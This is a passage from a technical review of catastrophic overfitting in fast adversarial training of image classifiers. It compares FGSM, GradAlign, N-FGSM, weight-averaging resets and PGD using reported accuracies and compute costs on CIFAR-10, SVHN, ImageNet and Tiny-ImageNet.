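Low alignment explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training produces it. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

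Every entry of the class pattern v(y) is −1 or +1, so scaling it by β and adding it to an image changes each pixel value by β. Networks were then trained on the modified images using FGSM with a perturbation budget ε of 4/255 or 6/255. Training on unmodified CIFAR-10 does not collapse at these budgets. When β was much smaller than ε, the networks did not use the pattern and were about as robust as usual. When β was much larger than ε, the pattern alone was enough to classify images robustly. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

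A pattern added to an image at about the strength of the perturbation budget is an easy clue to the class, but an attacker can erase much of it. A robust network therefore has to combine it with the harder features of the original image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that combining them makes the network more non-linear, which eventually makes FGSM fail. Training then no longer penalizes reliance on the easy clue, and the network abandons the harder features. The researchers call this collapse a learning shortcut.

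Several measurements support this sequence. With β at 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, tests on images without the pattern and on images with another class's pattern showed that a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the original image. The FGSM-trained network did too until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied on the pattern alone. The curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, rose steeply under both methods, then levelled off under PGD but ended 100 times higher under FGSM.

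In a control experiment, they first removed everything in each image that overlapped with the patterns. The network then did not need to combine the two kinds of features. Curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they tried caused a collapse. This is good evidence that the interaction between features matters, at least for artificial patterns.

The evidence for natural images is weaker. Curvature follows a similar course on unmodified CIFAR-10, and removing fine detail from the images prevents the collapse at 8/255. On the filtered images, FGSM training reaches 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training. At 16/255, however, FGSM training on filtered images still ends at 0%, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

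Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also found that a collapsed network uses fewer features. They measured how much the network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. This score fell to 2.1 after the collapse, whereas it peaked at 25.6 in PGD training at 8/255. The score also falls late in PGD training, to 9.0, while the network remains fairly robust, so losing shared features accompanies the collapse but may not cause it.

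In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) liken the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns to a particular trigger pattern. They found evidence that FGSM perturbations contain weak patterns specific to each class, and that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights. One epoch of training on unmodified images relieves the problem, but it tends to return.

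### Weight drift during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the weights through the collapse. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights. The other was their exponential moving average, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each update, so it mainly reflects the last few thousand updates. Collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three seeds. Most of the change happened between two consecutive checkpoints:

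| Current weights | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Pan then took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and moved in a straight line from one to the other, computing new FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. On the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly in the second half of the path.

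Gradient descent moves weights back only if the training loss rises when they drift. Along these paths the loss barely rises, so Pan describes the collapse as a drift that training does almost nothing to correct. But the paths may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss suggests. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which gives the wrong classes part of the target probability. With this setting, even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for one that guesses. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a 7.5% change in a loss near 2 covers about a sixth of the range between those two values.

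Pan also found that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too. A steady pull towards the collapsed weights would explain this, while random drift would not, and such a pull fits the shortcut that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe better.

At the finer timescale, there was a short warning before robustness fell, as the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Very short attacks misleadingly suggested that robustness was improving. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network, so a brief PGD check during training needs enough steps to be reliable. Even a longer attack can miss the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that PGD did so on a 100-class version of ImageNet with added patterns, where only AutoAttack detected it.

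### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan proposed using the averaged weights to undo the collapse because they drift more slowly. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five.

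The threshold comes from earlier runs. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points over 600 healthy epochs, but it fell by at least 9.6 in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%.

Pan combined the reset with a stronger single-step method, which adds two penalties to keep the network's outputs on original and perturbed images close. Training takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the fastest comparable methods and about 2 for PGD. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack with resets averaged 50.45%, almost equal to the 50.49% of PGD training with weight averaging.

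Pan tested the reset on only four seeds, and calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. The other seed that had collapsed without resets stayed robust this time with no reset, probably because small changes to the procedure alter the random numbers used in training. The detection rule would have missed its original collapse, since held-out accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59% while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. The direct evidence for the reset therefore comes mainly from one seed, although Pan also rescued that seed by resetting at a fixed epoch, without a detection rule.

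The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights themselves lose robustness. With the usual limit on resets, accuracy under AutoAttack reached only 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights alone. Without the limit, the trainer reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

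## Preventing the collapse with GradAlign, and what it costs

A weight reset repairs a collapse after it has begun. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, is meant to keep it from happening at all. FGSM stops working when the input gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, so GradAlign adds a penalty for that change:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

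Here η is again a random perturbation within the budget, so the penalty Ω is one minus the gradient alignment. The trainer minimizes the usual loss on FGSM examples plus λ·Ω, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the ResNet-18 run in which alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, λ·Ω with λ = 0.2 would have risen from 0.01 to 0.19. The loss in plain FGSM training has no term for alignment.

GradAlign's penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with two older penalties, adding each to FGSM training and tuning its weight. One penalizes long gradients, and the other, CURE, penalizes the difference between the gradients at the image and at its FGSM example. At 8/255 all three prevented the collapse, with robust accuracies between 46.7% and 47.6%. At 16/255 the length penalty became unreliable, averaging 13.6% with a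 standard deviation of 11.2 points, while CURE reached 25.4% and GradAlign 28.9%. CURE kept about four points more clean accuracy, so GradAlign's advantage partly reflects a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### One training step

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    one pass on x gives g_1, the input gradient
    η ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
    one pass on x + η gives g_2, the input gradient there
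    δ ← ε · sign(g_1)
    total ← L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − cos(g_1, g_2))
    θ ← θ − τ · (gradient of total with respect to θ)
```

The last line takes the most computation. FGSM uses only the signs of g_1 and treats them as constants when it updates the weights. The penalty contains g_1 and g_2 themselves, so the update has to account for how both gradients change with the weights. This requires a derivative of a derivative, which software computes by double backpropagation. The software records the operations of the backward passes that produced g_1 and g_2, then backpropagates through them too.

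Plain FGSM training takes two passes per update. GradAlign adds a third, on x + η, and also requires backpropagating through two gradient computations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it took about three times as long as FGSM, equivalent to roughly six passes per update, compared with three for PGD-2 and eleven for PGD-10. GradAlign also needs more memory, so on ImageNet they had to use smaller minibatches in the later stages of training.

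### Choosing λ

Andriushchenko and Flammarion searched for the best λ at 8/255 and 16/255 and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. For CIFAR-10, λ was 0.2 at 8/255, 0.63 at 12/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. They chose the values at 8/255 and 16/255 by accuracy on the test set, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new images. The bias is probably small, because at 16/255 all values of λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. With much smaller values, some or all runs collapsed.

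The settings transfer less well to other training set-ups. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues trained with GradAlign at 8/255 on a longer schedule. λ = 0.2 did not prevent the collapse, and they had to raise it to 0.632. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, so the learning-rate schedule probably matters. De Jorge and colleagues also had to raise λ for a wider network on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they found no competitive setting for budgets of 6/255 or more. Anyone using GradAlign on a new problem will therefore probably have to search for λ, and each trial run takes three times as much compute as FGSM training.

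### Results at two budgets

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, PreAct ResNet-18 was trained without early stopping and evaluated with PGD-50 attacks using ten restarts. The figures are averages over five seeds. An epoch-pass is again one forward-backward run over the training set, and the GradAlign entry is based on an assumed six passes per update.

| Training | Epoch-passes | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
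|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 60 | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | about 180 | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 90 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% ± 14.00 |
| PGD-10 | 330 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, GradAlign turned FGSM from a complete failure into the most robust single-step method in the table. But PGD-2 had slightly better clean and robust accuracy. The 0.85-point difference in robust accuracy is small for a test on 1,000 images and may not be real, but GradAlign still needs twice as many passes as PGD-2.

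At 16/255, FGSM, FGSM-RS and the free method ended with no robustness. PGD-2 collapsed in some runs but not others, which explains its large standard deviation. The robust accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign varied by only 0.7 points and came within 4.4 points of PGD-10's, using a little over half as many passes. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 also prevented its collapses and gave 29.8% robust accuracy. GradAlign is therefore worth the extra computation at budgets where training with only a few attack steps has become unreliable. These budgets have limited practical use, since even the PGD-10 network trained at 16/255 misclassifies about 40% of unmodified images.

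SVHN shows the same pattern at smaller budgets. PGD-2 was more robust than GradAlign at 8/255 (47.3% against 42.1%), but at 12/255 it averaged 14.3% and varied widely between runs, while GradAlign reached 24.0%.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. It reached 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6%, and adding the GradAlign penalty gave 41.4%, 30.5% and 20.3% for about three times the computation. FGSM-RS did collapse at 6/255, though each result comes from a single run. In a similar experiment by de Jorge and colleagues, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% at 6/255, while FGSM-RS reached 16.5%. This adds to the suspicion that chance, or some small detail of the set-up, decides which method fails at that budget.

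A penalty on gradients might mask them instead of making the network robust, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack. At 8/255, accuracy was 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with FGSM-RS, which is 3.0 and 2.3 points lower than under PGD. Many published models also lose 2 to 3 points, so the penalty does not appear to create false robustness at this budget. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell from 28.88% under PGD to 20.56% under AutoAttack, so PGD evidently overstates robustness considerably at the larger budget.

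### Robust overfitting

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting, which develops more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on adversarial training examples but raises it on adversarial test examples. This also happens in PGD training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint recovers much of the lost robustness. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, which limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, using an earlier checkpoint reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

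Robust overfitting is gradual and, unlike a catastrophic collapse, leaves the network robust on its training images. GradAlign preserves the local linearity that FGSM needs, so there is little reason to expect it to close the gap between training and test robustness. The long runs in *Make Some Noise* confirm this. With λ high enough to prevent a collapse, GradAlign reached 47.86% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint but only 36.17% at the end of training. The 30-epoch schedule ended at 48.14%, so training for longer did not improve robust accuracy even at the best checkpoint.

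### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues looked for a way to get GradAlign's stability without its second derivatives. Their method, N-FGSM, changes two details of FGSM-RS. It draws the starting noise from a wider range, by default twice the budget, and it does not clip the result:

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-2\varepsilon,\, 2\varepsilon]^d$$

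The two changes belong together. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the noise moves a pixel value by +12/255 and the gradient there is positive. The gradient step then takes the value to +20/255. Clipping would bring it back to +8/255, where clipping the noise alone would have put it, so the gradient step would have had no effect. N-FGSM avoids this by treating the noisy image as the starting point of the attack. Each update still takes two passes.

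N-FGSM's training examples can differ from the original image by up to three times the budget. The typical length of its perturbations is about 1.53ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM and 0.89ε√d for FGSM-RS. Yet N-FGSM doesn't fail sooner than either, as it should if short perturbations were the only way to prevent the collapse, so the noise must help in some other way. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that it smooths the loss surface as GradAlign does, but their direct evidence is mainly plots of the loss around images.

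Their ablations show that the noise has to grow with the gradient step. At 8/255 with noise of up to ε, robust accuracy was 49.68% for a step of 1.25ε but 0% for a step of 1.5ε. Without noise, training collapsed even with long steps. Random noise also lowers clean accuracy much less than a gradient step of similar size, because most random directions barely change the loss.

The comparison below shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over three seeds.

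| Budget | N-FGSM (2 passes) | GradAlign (about 6) | PGD-2 (3) | PGD-10 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 48.14% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 34.51% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| 14/255 | 32.11% | 30.36% | 22.89% ± 15.26 | 36.02% |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 26.64% | 9.60% ± 13.37 | 32.22% |

PGD-2 is more robust than GradAlign up to 12/255 and starts to collapse at 14/255, so GradAlign is useful on CIFAR-10 only at very large perturbations. At those sizes, N-FGSM is slightly more robust and takes a third of the computation. GradAlign keeps one to two points more clean accuracy at 8/255 and 12/255. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, N-FGSM's accuracy falls to 19.00% and GradAlign's to 18.40%. Both lose about the same amount, which suggests that the large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy comes from the perturbation budget, not the gradient penalty.

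N-FGSM is also easier to set up, though it still needs some tuning. Noise of 2ε worked in all but one of the PreAct ResNet-18 experiments, but with the wider network, de Jorge and colleagues had to change the noise or the step size at the largest perturbation budgets. N-FGSM also trails PGD-10 by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255.

### The methods under one protocol

Comparisons between papers are unreliable because the networks, schedules and extra techniques differ. In April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase. They trained the same network with each method for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, without additional data, and reported averages and standard deviations over three seeds. The selection below adds LIET, a single-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so their measurement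 of its score is not independent.

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

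GradAlign and N-FGSM perform equally well to within the variation between random seeds, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long. On CIFAR-100, GradAlign reaches 25.37% and N-FGSM reaches 24.86%.

The benchmark also includes Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels:

| Training, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
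|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 36.06% | 13.51% ± 0.12 | 138 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.91% | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 136 |
| GradAlign | 45.43% | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 599 |
| LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 191 |
| PGD | 51.37% | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 476 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 476 |

Here GradAlign took about ten hours, 26% longer than PGD training, and produced a less robust network than PGD with weight averaging. PGD took about 3.5 times as long as N-FGSM on both datasets, while GradAlign went from 2.9 times as long to 4.4 times. Since GradAlign is meant to avoid the long training time of multi-step methods, there is no reason to use it when it takes longer than they do.

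The rankings still depend on the protocol. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also tested on Tiny-ImageNet, but with a different network and schedule. The free method scored 13.67% under AutoAttack, ahead of N-FGSM at 12.71% and GradAlign at 12.64%. The free method's score is almost the same as in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but the other two are five to six points lower. A method that does well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. NuAT, another single-step method, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where N-FGSM reached 24.86%.

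### How checkpoint selection hides collapses

Pan and Yao measure accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images during training and evaluate the checkpoint with the highest score. If a run collapses at epoch 20 and never recovers, the table gives results for a checkpoint from before the collapse. Gui and colleagues report the best and last checkpoints separately, and in one of their FGSM-RS runs, robust accuracy fell from 43.25% at the best checkpoint to 1.23% at the last.

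Weight averaging hides more collapses. Pan used the benchmark's published training curves to identify 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of these runs, and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

A small spread between seeds therefore doesn't prove that training is stable. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% in the benchmark with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, but it collapsed with every seed Pan tried when rerunning it. The averaged weights from those runs kept some robustness each time.

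Choosing the best checkpoint is a legitimate way to obtain a usable network, and the AutoAttack scores are valid for the networks that Pan and Yao tested. However, these scores do not show that a method prevents collapse. Relying on checkpoint selection also means spending compute on every epoch after the collapse.

### The fair reference for PGD

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Whether this holds depends on the version of PGD. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM beats plain PGD by 3.4 points but trails PGD with weight averaging by 2.7. According to the benchmark's description, every method uses averaging. But the benchmark lists PGD both with and without it, and the two results differ by six points, so the plain version was evidently trained without averaging.

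The single-step methods all used averaging, so PGD should use it too. Averaging adds about one minute to a run of nearly two hours. Robust overfitting probably explains much of the difference, since plain PGD has higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, as expected after training for too long.

On CIFAR-10, LIET scores half a point below this reference and takes 37% of its training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference between the two is within the spread between seeds. Pan's weight-reset method comes closer to the reference on CIFAR-10, at 50.45%, but takes longer than LIET. GradAlign scores 2.5 points below the reference on CIFAR-10 and takes 80% of its training time.
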